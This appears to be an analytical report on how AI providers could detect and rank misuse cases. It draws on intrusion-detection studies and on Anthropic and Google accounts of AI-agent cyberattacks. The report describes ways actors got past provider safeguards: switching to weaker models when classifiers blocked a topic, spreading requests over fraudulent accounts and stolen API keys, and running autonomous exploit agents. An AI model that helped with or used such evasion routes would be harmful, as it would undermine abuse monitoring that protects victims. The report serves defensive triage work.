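Ranking by alert count puts the scanner first and the intruder last, and adding up the points gives the same order. Counting tactics moves the scanner to the bottom but puts the harmless server at the top. Only the sequence score puts the intruder first, because the intruder scores 9 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 6,561, while the other two sources never get beyond a single step.

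The intruder's four actions outscore the scanner only if they can be linked from the logs. Otherwise, RapSheet would treat them as four separate groups with 9 points each, the same score as the scanner.

### RapSheet's results

Hassan and colleagues tested RapSheet for a week on 34 computers that a product development team at Symantec used for its normal work. Security experts carried out five simulated attacks on three of the machines. Three of the attacks were versions of the same one, modelled on the Russian espionage group APT29. The endpoint software raised 58,096 alerts, and only 1.9% came from the attacks.

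RapSheet sorted the alerts into 681 groups, of which five were attacks. Its sequence score had an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.79 for a simpler score that multiplied the points of all the alerts in a group regardless of order. A threshold low enough to catch all five attacks also flagged 2.2% of the false groups, or about 15. In the paper's ranked list, 11 false groups scored above the lowest-scoring attack, so an analyst working from the top would have found all five attacks in the first 16 groups.

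These are some of the 16:

| Group | Alerts | Rank by alerts, among the 16 | Rank by sequence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee moving company files | 54 | 6 | 1 |
| Simulated attack | 992 | 2 | 2 |
| False alarm | 52,403 | 1 | 4 |
| Simulated attack | 26 | 11 (tied) | 5 |
| Simulated attack by the Chinese group APT3 | 13 | 14 | 15 |

One false group contained 90% of all the alerts. A ranking by volume would have put it first, and RapSheet still ranked it fourth. The highest score went to an employee who had compressed sensitive files on several machines and sent them to the company's own account on an outside website. The employee had a legitimate reason but followed the steps of a data theft in order. An AI company would have the same difficulty with a professional security tester, whose work deliberately follows the order of an attack.

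Five attacks are too few for a precise estimate. RapSheet also analyzed each computer separately, so it could not track an intruder from one to the next.

### Following logins between machines

*Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for detecting lateral movement, in which an attacker moves from one machine to another within a network, using only records of who logged in where. Guru and colleagues found lateral movement to be the best single marker of high-risk AI accounts. The Hopper study used 15 months of records from the file-storage company Dropbox, covering 784 million logins between 2,327 machines. Most were automatic and harmless, such as print jobs, and removing these left about 3.5 million.

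Hopper, the detector developed by Ho and colleagues, looks for a path of logins on which the user switches to somebody else's credentials and reaches a machine that the original user could not. Someone who breaks into an ordinary employee's laptop usually has to do this, because the employee can't open the most valuable systems and the intruder must steal a more powerful account to reach them. Flagging logins simply because they take a new route would have produced over 24,000 alerts, since employees also take new routes when they return from holiday, take over a colleague's duties or repair machines they rarely use.

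Suppose someone logs in from Alice's laptop to a shared server, and someone then logs in from that server to a password server as Bob. Hopper links the two logins into a path if they are less than 24 hours apart. If Bob had not recently used the shared server, the person on Alice's laptop must have switched to Bob's credentials, and Hopper raises an alert if Alice has no record of using the password server in the past month. If Bob had also recently used the shared server, either person could have made the second login. Hopper then scores the path by how rare its logins are, and raises an alert only if the path is among the most suspicious of the past month. The company sets how many of these uncertain alerts it can handle, which was five a day in the main test.

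Hopper detected 309 of 327 attacks, or 94.5%, with an average of nine false alarms a day. An earlier detector that looked for unusual logins produced nearly eight times as many false alarms when it detected the same number of attacks. When Ho and colleagues limited it to as many false alarms as Hopper, it detected 156 attacks.

All but one of the attacks were simulations, with three different goals:

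| Goal of the attacker | Detected |
|---|---|
| Spread to as many as 50 machines, like ransomware | 107 of 110 (97%) |
| Reach any machine that the first victim could not | 103 of 110 (94%) |
| Take the shortest route to a valuable server | 99 of 107 (93%) |

The last row includes an exercise by Dropbox's own team of professional attackers, which Hopper ranked as that day's most suspicious path. Hopper looks at the kind of movement, and volume made little difference to it: attackers who spread widely were only slightly easier to catch than those who went straight to a valuable server.

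Nine of Hopper's 18 misses came from wrong information about who owned a machine. In the other nine, the intruder kept to routes that employees often used. Malware could also evade Hopper by waiting on a shared server for more than 24 hours and then acting when a legitimate user logged in.

The simulation somewhat favours Hopper because the simulated attackers set out to reach machines that their first victim could not access, which is one of the two signs Hopper detects. At a company where most employees can access everything, an intruder may never need a second account. With nine false alarms a day and one intrusion a year, only about one alert in 3,300 would be real.

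An AI company has no access to its users' victims' login records, so it can't run Hopper.

### Doubts about the test results

Many newer detectors also trace causal links between programs and files, and their developers often report nearly perfect results. In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) audited the code of nine of these detectors and found faults that show how easily such results can be misleading. RapSheet and Hopper were not among the nine.

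Only seven of the 994 alarms from one detector, ThreaTrace, pointed to something that its own answer key marked as part of the attack, yet its reported precision (normally the share of alarms that are correct) was 0.94. The scoring method credited it with everything on the answer key within two steps of an alarm and ignored false alarms that were equally close to the attack.

Four of the nine detectors used the correct answers for the test data when choosing their settings. For two of these, Moon and colleagues measured the effect on a score from 0 to 1 that summarises how many attacks a detector finds at different levels of precision. Without the answers, the average score fell by 0.16 to 0.33. In the worst case, it fell from 0.76 to 0.42.

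The number of false alarms can also depend on how much harmless data the developers had. A common method raises an alarm whenever something looks more suspicious than anything in a sample of normal activity. If the test data resemble the sample, the expected number of false alarms is

harmless items in the test / (items in the sample + 1)

In a test with 100,000 harmless items, a sample of 50,000 gives about two false alarms, and a sample of 500 gives about 200. When Moon and colleagues shrank the sample for one detector, the median number of false alarms rose from two to 464, although the detector had not changed.

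A good overall score does not guarantee a useful queue. One version of a detector scored a respectable 0.50, yet an analyst would have had to read 6,754 items to reach the last of the attacks. In another test, which limited analysts to ten alerts in a given period, the system discarded two correct alerts because earlier ones had already filled the ten places. Noisy cases can therefore keep analysts from seeing a serious one even when the detector has recognised it.

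In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) re-tested several detectors under stricter rules that kept the test period separate from the tuning data. They conclude that claims about which design works best depend heavily on the test data and procedure.

Tracing causes is also harder in practice than in most research. In *How to Effectively Trace Provenance on Windows Endpoint Detection & Response Telemetry*, Liu, Inam and colleagues (2026) explain that researchers mostly use detailed logs from Linux, while Windows produces much noisier graphs and commercial security software records fewer details. Hassan and colleagues had run into this problem with RapSheet and had to collect an extra kind of Windows message themselves, because the chains of causes broke without it.

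### When more alerts do mean more

None of this makes counting useless. Each new stage in a linked chain is further evidence of an attack, as Bayes' theorem shows when written in terms of odds:

odds of an attack = starting odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₖ

Each L is the probability of a stage occurring in an attack divided by its probability in innocent activity, given the earlier stages. Suppose the odds of an attack start at 1 to 10,000 and each linked stage is ten times as likely in an attack as in innocent activity. After one stage the odds are 1 to 1,000, and after four they are even.

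For repeated alerts L is close to 1, because both harmless and malicious programs tend to keep breaking the same rule. An analyst therefore learns almost nothing from the scanner's last 4,999 alerts about whether an attack is under way. Alerts for different tactics are better evidence, but on a busy machine they can easily come from unrelated programs, though this is less likely if the alerts are causally linked.

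RapSheet's score rises with breadth because it multiplies the points for each additional tactic in the chain. Ranking by the number of alerts might also have worked fairly well once RapSheet had grouped them by cause. The five attacks produced between 13 and 992 alerts each, while the 665 groups outside the top 16 averaged about six. Hassan and colleagues did not test this ranking, and it would still have put the false group with 52,403 alerts first.

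Moon and colleagues found more evidence that event counts can help detection when they corrected a programming error in a detector called Velox. Velox was meant to judge each program or file by fixed properties such as its type, but the error also gave it information about how many events had involved that item. In a version that used only the type, correcting the error lowered the detector's score in every paired comparison on two test machines, so the amount of activity had been helping that version. In versions that used more detailed properties, the effect of the correction varied from machine to machine.

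A long chain may also indicate severity, since an intruder who has completed four stages has fewer left. But Hassan and colleagues tested whether groups of alerts were real attacks and did not measure how much damage each could do. Their imitation of an attack by the hacking group APT3 had reached lateral movement but still ranked below 11 false alarms.

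## What marks out a capable actor, and whether capability predicts harm

A detector that follows an intruder from stage to stage can show how far an attack has progressed, but not how skilled the intruder is. Investigators also want to know the intruder's skill, because they expect skilled actors to do more damage. That expectation is useful for triage only if skill leaves recognisable traces in an account's records and skilled actors do cause more harm.

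### What sophistication means

In 2015, the security company Kaspersky called a hacking group named Equation one of the most sophisticated in the world. Equation, which was probably part of the American National Security Agency, could hide malware in a hard drive's built-in software, where it survived even if the owner wiped the disk. That year, the British telecoms company TalkTalk also described a break-in at its mobile sales site as "sophisticated and coordinated". At least one of TalkTalk's breaches that year reportedly relied on a method many years old, and police arrested three teenagers and a 20-year-old.

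In *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations* (Belfer Center, 2017), Ben Buchanan argued that victims exaggerate their attackers' skill to excuse poor security or support an insurance claim, and that security companies exaggerate it to attract attention. People also tend to call any successful attack sophisticated, although a crude method can work against a careless company and an advanced one can fail.

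Buchanan proposed grading the parts of an operation separately: where the tools come from, how the operators use and test them, how the malware communicates, how well it persists on a machine, and how well the operators keep the operation secret. The operators' speed, their mistakes and the difficulty of the mission count too.

Even careful grading can underestimate an actor. Capable groups have reason to use the least advanced method that will do the job, which Buchanan calls the conservation of sophistication. Public tools are cheap, and they give investigators fewer clues about who used them. Researchers believe that Equation used its hard-drive technique only five times. For a successful attack, then,

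skill shown ≈ the smaller of the actor's skill and the skill the target demands

An investigator can infer the minimum skill an intruder needed for a break-in, but not how much more skill the intruder has. If breaking into a company takes a skill of 3 out of 10, a group with a skill of 9 and a novice with a skill of 3 will look alike. With AI models, an investigator can't infer even the minimum, because a novice whose model supplies the missing knowledge may carry out an attack that used to require a skill of 7.

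### Hands-on work in a live network

A good marker of capable actors is hard to fake and stays rare as models improve. The best marker in Anthropic's June 2026 study was hands-on work inside a victim's network. This is fairly hard to fake because the requests usually contain output from machines the user has reached. But the output doesn't show whether the user had permission. GTG-1002's operators posed as security testers, and some attackers practise on their own copies of a product before using an exploit on anyone else.

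The marker is also becoming more common. Anthropic's September 2026 collection describes criminals who give an AI agent a stolen password and a general goal, then let it explore the network, write and run scripts, and report back. Often, the operator may not understand the victim's systems.

Hands-on work is therefore poor evidence of a skilled person at the keyboard, but still evidence of danger, because it means the attacker is in a position to steal something. It becomes less useful for choosing between actors as more of them do it.

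### Scaffolding

Anthropic expected this erosion in June and predicted that scaffolding would last longer as a marker. Three months later, it reported that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of actor it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals. This is partly because people can now download the scaffolding. PentAGI, a publicly available set of AI agents for attacking computer systems, reproduces much of what GTG-1002 built, and several operations in the September collection ran on it or something derived from it.

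In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on an attacker who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, the attacker built an autonomous system from a coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions, and used it to collect thousands of login details in under six hours. Its agents fixed their own errors and changed network addresses without an operator. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* attributes the campaign to a group called TeamPCP, while SiliconANGLE mentions only a suspected criminal motive.

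According to SecurityBrief Asia, Google still considered this an incremental shift. The company had not seen attackers use fully autonomous systems to exploit zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) against real targets.

By the end of October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) was advising defenders on "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers using ARTEX and similar frameworks, which automate security testing. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group announced that this kind of activity had crossed "a significant threshold". The main case was a system called exploit_agent, which Google's researchers found on an exposed server. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, describes how it worked:

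1. It examined the updates that software developers released.
2. It identified which flaws the updates repaired.
3. It wrote attacks on those flaws for use against computers that had not yet installed the update.
4. It tried the attacks without a hacker directing each step.

The November case is consistent with what Google said in September about zero-days, because exploit_agent attacked flaws that developers had already found and fixed. But it shows that an attacker could automate everything from choosing a flaw to exploiting it.

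The operator of exploit_agent used advanced scaffolding but does not look especially capable by Buchanan's criteria, because the attack tools and data stolen from victims were on a server that outsiders could find. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, adds that such tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave traces that are easy to notice.

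Anthropic's June prediction could still be partly right. Scaffolding could be uncommon within each class of actor even if it appears in all of them, and the September collection contains only notable cases. A group that builds and refines its own system may also use it more effectively than someone who downloads one. But nobody has shown that accounts that use scaffolding cause more harm than accounts that don't.

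### Autonomy and harm in three campaigns

The September collection calls autonomy and harm "separate axes". Autonomy makes an operation faster, larger and cheaper, but how severe it is depends on many other things. Three of the cases, which Anthropic labels with the letters GTG for "Generative Threat Group", show how far the two can diverge:

| | GTG-20006 | GTG-10007 | GTG-50029 |
|---|---|---|---|
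| Who | Russian espionage group | Chinese-speaking espionage group that included two undergraduates | One French-speaking hacktivist |
| Organisations targeted | More than 20 | About 50 | 42 |
| Known results | Mail from at least eight organisations, plus other break-ins | Data or access from three organisations | Internal access to at least 14 organisations |
| Role of people | Made each targeting decision | Carried out intrusions, while research and collection ran unattended | Set the goals for largely autonomous agents |

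GTG-10007 had the most elaborate automation, with a lead agent that divided work among many others running in parallel. One workflow searched network appliance software for flaws and produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Another 13 agents collected documents from public military and government websites on a schedule. Yet Anthropic describes only three organisations from which the group obtained data or access, including an education company that lost students' personal data.

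The hacktivist, working alone, got into a third of the organisations on the list. The Russian group, whose operators made each targeting decision themselves, stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and the WhatsApp conversations of Ukrainian and Russian speakers. Its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. The Russian campaign may therefore have been the most harmful of the three, at least to national security, even though it was the least autonomous.

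These comparisons are rough because Anthropic sees only part of each campaign, and GTG-10007 could use its stored exploits later. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that the Russian campaign hit more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's figure is for organisations "targeted", which includes some that appeared in the group's planning or scouting.

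Autonomy could even lower the average harm of an attack. A criminal who wants money will attack a target if

p × V > c

where p is the chance of success, V is what the data would bring in and c is the cost of trying. Suppose a small firm's data is worth $5,000 and an attack has a 10% chance of success. The expected income is $500, so the attack isn't worthwhile if it takes $2,000 of skilled labour, but it is if agents can do it for $50. Anthropic expects this change in costs to encourage more attacks on targets that used to be marginal. The new attacks would be numerous and mostly minor, so a rise in activity would come partly from the least serious cases.

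### Custom tools and stored memory

Custom tools used to be good evidence that an actor had resources, but AI has made them much weaker evidence. The hacktivist wrote a scanner for accidentally published API keys, developed an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and built a search engine for tens of millions of rows of stolen personal data. Anthropic notes that one person built the entire search engine.

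GTG-10007 found several new flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own laboratory. Two of its operators were students, one of whom was applying for a job in offensive cyber operations. Unless such students are far more capable than their status suggests, finding new flaws in well-defended products is also becoming a weaker sign that a group is among the best.

Memory kept between sessions is evidence of planning. GTG-10007 saved its target lists, stolen passwords, progress and standing instructions so that an agent could resume a campaign in a later session. Similarly, Anthropic found influence operators reusing files of political doctrine almost word for word in hundreds of sessions, and one operator was preparing a course to teach others the workflow.

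Ordinary programmers also keep notes for their AI agents, so the existence of such a file reveals little about the user. But the provider can read the notes whenever a model uses them, because the software must include them in a request. A reviewer may learn more from a single request that contains a list of victims and their passwords than from a long series of requests for code. Actors could avoid exposing sensitive details by leaving them out of the notes, but their agents would then have less information to use.

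### Choice of target

Buchanan argues that differences in skill matter most against hard targets. Most victims, however, are not hard targets. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, reported that the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 still resulted from basic human and systemic failures. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said in November 2026 that attackers were mostly using known flaws that nobody had fixed, but faster and on a larger scale.

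A difficult target is better evidence of what an actor wants than of the actor's skill, because anyone can try to break into a defence ministry. The target is also hard to disguise for long, since someone who wants a ministry's documents must eventually approach the ministry or somebody connected with it.

A capable actor may approach its targets indirectly. GTG-20006 broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, then redirected guests' connections to try to install malware on their devices. It was especially interested in guests connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers. A reviewer who saw only the attacks on the Wi-Fi companies might have taken the group for ordinary criminals. Its other targets revealed the pattern, since most had to do with Ukraine or military drones.

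Choice of targets should remain a useful marker for longer than custom tools, because AI doesn't change which victims matter. Automation can still make this marker less clear by making target lists longer and less selective. A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 found a method that worked against one AI company and tried it on about 30 such companies in roughly four days. The actor's real goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, which an analyst could not have inferred from the length of the list.

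### Concealing identity and purpose

Nearly all the actors in the September collection tried to hide their identity or location with foreign phone numbers, rented servers, false identities and resellers. Anybody can buy these services, and people with harmless aims have a reason to use them. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China or Russia, so people there have to hide their location to use it. In 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, the company found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

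How well an actor hides is a better sign of capability than whether it hides at all. One of the extortionists in the collection ran a large password-harvesting operation but left a server address and several login tokens exposed. By contrast, the group Project Sauron used different infrastructure and techniques for each target and avoided public detection for at least five years, according to Buchanan. This marker is limited for triage because the groups that hide best may never enter the queue.

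Actors can also hide what they are doing. According to Anthropic, openly malicious intent often suggests that an actor is not very sophisticated, because capable actors know that providers are watching and keep their requests plausible. A weapons team in northern Yemen split its work on missile guidance software over many sessions and hid what the software was for. A Russian procurement manager made mundane-looking requests for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, but also used Claude to write briefings on how to get around European export controls, which made the purpose clear.

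However, appearing innocent is not evidence of skill. Suppose 90% of skilled malicious actors and 99.9% of ordinary users never mention a harmful aim. A reviewer who finds no such mention should then think it slightly less likely that the user is a skilled malicious actor. A contradiction can incriminate a user, such as a harmless explanation in one session and a different one in another. Reviewers can find such contradictions only if they read the sessions together.

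An unskilled user who openly announces a plan to hurt somebody may still be able to carry it out.

### Two biological research projects

Purpose is hardest to judge in biology, because the same experiment can help people design a vaccine or a weapon. The September collection describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. It points out that most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Scientists in such a programme may therefore have no malicious purpose to conceal.

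Two of the cases show the risk of ranking users by how many messages they send. In the first, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about a virus with pandemic potential. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this subject on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. The models helped with planning, data analysis and editing, and Anthropic judged this help mainly clerical.

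In the second case, a user asked the much stronger Opus 5 for a grant application for research on another family of viruses, and it drafted a complete one in about an hour. The model supplied the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. The classifiers did not intervene because the application was explicitly about weakening a virus.

The second case was probably more serious if severity means uplift, although it involved far less activity. A weaker model may also need more messages to do the same work, so a high message count can indicate low uplift. If severity instead means the danger of the research itself, the first case was arguably worse, and ranking the two by message count would have given the right order only by luck.

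A provider always knows how strong its own models are, but it may not know the strength of other companies' models or a user's skill or purpose. In a third case, a platform serving dozens of life scientists used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, so Anthropic's records of those users would leave out the requests that mattered most.

### When the account is not the actor

The grant application came through a reseller's account, which served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Because that volume came from the reseller's whole business, a reviewer who attributed it to one scientist would have inferred an enormous research effort. A reviewer who dismissed the account because it belonged to a reseller might have missed the application.

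Spreading pooled requests across many accounts can also make heavy use look light. Anthropic found that the Chinese company Moonshot had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day. One of the customers, who Anthropic thinks was probably connected to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a particular person and believed the answers came from Moonshot's Kimi model. No single account's volume would have pointed to this customer.

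Stolen API keys mix an attacker's requests with those of a legitimate customer. The hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. If an attacker spreads 10,000 requests evenly over 50 keys, each owner's total rises by only 200. GTG-50020 also switched to a victim's keys as soon as it stole them. Demand for such access seems to be growing. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports Google's finding that underground prices for stolen AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled in 2026.

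The number of accounts can be misleading even when investigators know which ones belong together. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a small Russian team that was developing software for attack drones, but eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work. Adding up the activity in all nine would have exaggerated the team's misuse, and averaging it would have hidden the misuse in the remaining account.

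All the markers of capability can be attributed to the wrong actor. A stolen API key can make a novice's requests appear to come from an established software company, and a reseller's account can mix one customer's scaffolding with another's choice of target.

### Skill, intent and access to a strong model

No published data compare how well skill, intent and model access predict actual harm. The closest figure comes from Guru and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.28 between technical skill and the rest of their risk score, which measures concern more than damage. The cases still provide some evidence.

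Skill is probably the weakest of the three for most computer crime. Many victims have not fixed known flaws, and a model can supply much of the knowledge needed to exploit them. Skill should matter more against well-defended targets, where an attacker has to stay hidden for months and recover from mistakes. Exploit_agent does not show that a model can do this for a careless operator, because Google did not disclose how many organisations Exploit_agent had broken into.

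Access to a strong model is harder to assess. The attackers in Anthropic's cyber cases all used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and the company found no malicious activity in those cases on its more powerful Fable and Mythos models. The state spies and the lone hacktivist had access to similar models, so differences in access can't explain why their results differed. This is range restriction again, so the cases don't show that stronger models add no danger. GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to reach the unreleased Claude model, all unsuccessfully, which suggests that at least one attacker expected a better model to be very useful.

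Anthropic now considers intent, rather than sophistication, the main difference between state and criminal groups. But intent could distinguish the groups without predicting severity. People who intend harm also don't always cause it. The Yemeni team clearly wanted a working missile, but its test of a guided rocket appears to have failed.

Still, intent helps determine what happens after a break-in. An extortionist who steals a political party's membership records may demand money for them. The hacktivist published such records, which exposed everyone listed to harassment, whether or not the party would have paid. The two thefts could involve the same techniques, model and number of requests.

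Intent may matter more than it used to because help from AI models narrows the relative gap in ability between actors. Suppose the harm an actor does depends on ability multiplied by intended damage, and ability is personal skill plus help from a model. Without a model, an actor with a skill of 8 has four times the ability of an actor with a skill of 2. If a model adds 10 to each, their abilities are 18 and 12, and the first has only one and a half times as much. Differences in intended damage then account for more of the difference in harm.

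For computer intrusions, this makes intent the best of the three predictors, as long as reviewers judge it by the actor's targets and use of stolen data, not by the actor's claims. In biology, access varies much more, and uplift could too, because few people have the necessary expertise and providers restrict what their strongest models will do. But to get from a grant application to a dangerous organism, the researchers would also need a laboratory, biological materials and practical skill, none of which a provider can measure by counting messages.

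## How the ranking of cases could be redesigned

A monitoring team can rank cases by estimating how much harm each could do. The estimate can draw on all the markers of danger, such as an actor's targets and how far an attack has got, so the team doesn't have to decide first which marker is best. Banks do something similar when they multiply the chance of fraud by the amount of a payment. An AI company has no payment amount to use, so it has to guess how large the harm would be. It should also consider what a review would achieve and how long it would take.

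### Expected harm per hour of work

The expected harm of a case is the probability that the user is malicious times the harm they would do if they succeeded. A review helps only if the company can still prevent some of that harm, so the next factor is the share that acting now would prevent. An hour spent on one case is also an hour lost to the others, so the rule divides by the hours of work:

priority = probability of malice × harm if it succeeds × share prevented by acting now ÷ hours of work

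The four cases below are invented, and so are all their numbers. Harm is in arbitrary units.

| Case | Probability of malice | Harm if it succeeds | Share prevented | Hours | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: bulk scam text, 40,000 requests | 0.95 | 10 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.4 |
| B: a hobbyist's malware, 35 techniques | 0.3 | 5 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.15 |
| C: 60 requests from inside a hospital's network | 0.4 | 500 | 0.8 | 8 | 20 |
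| D: biology research that could help make a vaccine or a weapon | 0.05 | 5,000 | 0.2 | 10 | 5 |

Ranking by requests puts A first, and ranking by techniques puts B first. The rule puts C first and B last. A reviewer can expect to prevent 160 units of harm by spending eight hours on C, compared with 19 by spending them on four cases like A.

The share of harm prevented depends on how easily the actor could carry on after a ban. The scammer can switch to another company's model, whereas warning the hospital quickly could help it remove the intruder. The share can also change while a case waits. If the intruder copies most of the patient records by tomorrow, it might fall from 0.8 to 0.1, which would lower the priority from 20 to 2.5, about the same as A's. The case would be just as serious, but acting on it would prevent much less harm. A team therefore has to keep recalculating the priorities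 of waiting cases.

The ranking depends heavily on guesses about rare harms. If the probability of malice in D is 0.5% instead of 5%, its priority drops from 5 to 0.5, well below A's. The two cases swap ranks at about 2.4%, and a reviewer probably can't tell a 2% chance from a 5% chance by reading a scientist's messages. The harm figures are just as uncertain and vary even more. They differ by a factor of 1,000 across the table, while the hours differ by a factor of five.

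A short first look can reduce the time a team risks wasting on such a case. Suppose a biologist could spend half an hour on D and clear 80% of innocent researchers without ever clearing a malicious one. About 24% of cases like D would then go on to the full ten-hour review, so the average case would take 2.9 hours. The expected harm prevented would still be 50 units, so the team would prevent about 17 units per hour instead of 5, without needing a better initial guess about D.

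Because the rule multiplies its factors, a zero for any one of them makes the whole priority zero. Guru and colleagues avoided this problem by adding the parts of their ARiES score. A team can reduce the problem by estimating the probability that the case ends in harm, whoever causes it, so that an exploit written by accident still counts. The team should also not enter zero just because it has no evidence.

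### Questions instead of a score

Reviewers may reasonably object that these numbers are subjective and that they need simpler rules. People who repair software flaws have had the same argument, because they too have more cases than time. For years they mostly ranked flaws by CVSS, a numerical severity score. In a guide to *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization* (SSVC), the American cybersecurity agency CISA (2022) uses a decision tree with four questions instead:

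1. Are attackers already exploiting the flaw, or does a public method for doing so exist?
2. Could an attacker reliably automate the steps from finding targets to exploiting the flaw?
3. Would the attacker gain partial or total control of the software?
4. How badly could the attack affect essential services and people's well-being?

The answers lead to one of four decisions. *Track* means repairing the flaw on the usual schedule, and *Track\** means doing so while watching it more closely. *Attend* means involving supervisors and repairing it sooner, and *Act* means involving the organisation's leaders and repairing it as soon as possible. Only four of the 36 possible combinations of answers lead to *Act*, and all four concern flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

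CISA defines each level of harm with a description. For example, harm to the public is "irreversible" if several deaths are likely, and "material" if several people are likely to go bankrupt. Two analysts are more likely to agree on whether a case fits such a description than on whether it deserves 500 or 5,000 units. CISA also warns that judging a flaw's importance takes more than "simply counting devices or products present", because a few devices may provide an essential service.

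Analysts can't answer "unknown", so they have to choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events, which requires reliable historical evidence. AI companies have little of that for the rarest harms, so a decision tree would make their guesses more consistent but not necessarily more accurate.

A decision tree is easier to explain than a score made by multiplying four estimates. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* requires every question and outcome to be explainable to a non-expert. Meeting that requirement would help a reviewer who has to tell a manager or a banned customer why one case came before another.

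The American government has since moved further from severity scores. In June, CISA (2026) directed federal agencies to rank flaws by whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are known to exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* reports that agencies have three days to repair the most dangerous flaws and must also check whether an attacker has already got in. An AI company could copy that check, since banning an intruder's account doesn't remove the intruder from the victim's network. Agencies have until about 7 December 2026 to meet all the deadlines, so it's too early to know whether the new ranking works better. One security executive doubted that anyone would make sure agencies assessed risks properly instead of treating the assessment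 as a formality.

For AI misuse, the questions might be whether the actor already has access to a victim, whether the worst plausible harm is irreversible, and whether acting today would prevent much of that harm. Case C would get three yeses and go straight to an investigator. Case D would get a yes only for irreversible harm and go to a biologist within days. Case B would get no yeses and stay on file.

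But a decision tree can't rank cases that end up in the same group. If ten cases need immediate action and the team has time for three, the team still needs an estimate of harm per hour. Whoever writes the tree also decides how to compare different harms, such as how many thefts would matter as much as one death. A sensible compromise would be to sort cases into groups with a few questions, then rank the cases within each group using the formula with rounded numbers.

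### Separate queues

Case A shows why scaled abuse and rare severe cases need separate queues. Investigating A takes two hours, which is a poor use of an investigator's time. If software could recognise the scam and ban the account, leaving a person only three minutes of checking, A's priority would rise from 2.4 to 95, higher than C's. The company could then deal with thousands of such accounts without delaying the hospital case.

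Activity volume is useful for ranking cases in a queue for scaled abuse, where the cases resemble each other. In a queue for rare severe cases, ranking by volume could place someone breaking into a hospital's network below a busy but harmless security tester. That queue needs specialists who can judge the target, the stage of the attack and what the model contributed.

A company could reserve some review hours each week for biology, violence and other subjects where a mistake could kill people. D would then get a first look whether its probability of malice was 5% or 0.5%. The reservation should be flexible, given how strict quotas performed in the simulation of payment fraud.

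The most serious activity in an account should determine its queue. If an account sends 39,940 scam messages and 60 requests from inside a hospital's network, it should go in the intrusion queue. Sorting by the most common activity would hide the hospital case among the scams, and attackers could easily disguise an intrusion by adding a large volume of less serious activity.

### Grouping accounts and sessions

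The priority rule should apply to actors rather than accounts. If C's 60 requests came from four accounts, a reviewer might see 15 ordinary-looking questions in each and never learn that they concerned the same hospital.

Anthropic grouped together several clusters of suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters. The affiliates had their own tools and ways of working, but their methods and aims convinced investigators that they were part of the same operation. OpenAI may also ban a user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones.

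Sometimes the team has to split one account's activity into separate cases. If a thief uses a customer's stolen API key, the harmful requests belong in the thief's case, and banning the customer would punish the victim of the theft.

An actor can also spread an attack over many conversations in one account. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, describe a detector that tracks what a user has obtained from a model over time:

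1. Experts list the components that each kind of attack requires. For phishing, these might be a page that captures passwords, an email and instructions for hosting the page.
2. A language model reads the assistant's answers in each session and records which components they contain. It ignores the user's explanations, which could be false.
3. The detector combines the records of all the user's sessions and counts each component once, however often it appears.
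4. It flags the user when the combined list covers a chosen fraction of the components for any one attack.

If one session produces the page and three others produce versions of the email, the user has two of the three components for phishing. Another hundred emails would leave the total at two. Magnet therefore measures a kind of breadth, but only within one attack. A user with one component from each of 20 different attacks would have a wide range of activity but would not have all the components for any one attack.

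Isak and Dressman compared three detectors in 336 scenarios that mixed attacks with ordinary conversations:

| What the detector examined | Precision | Share of attacks found | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96% | 45% | 61% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 95% | 72% | 82% |
| Components from all sessions (Magnet) | about 95% | 75% | 84% |

Most of the improvement came from looking at sessions together. Magnet's lead over the detector that kept 20 messages was small, but Magnet was less affected by repeated messages. When the researchers repeated the messages from one session 25 times, the share of attacks found by the 20-message detector fell from 59% to 43%, because the copies crowded out other evidence. Magnet's share fell from 73% to 66%.

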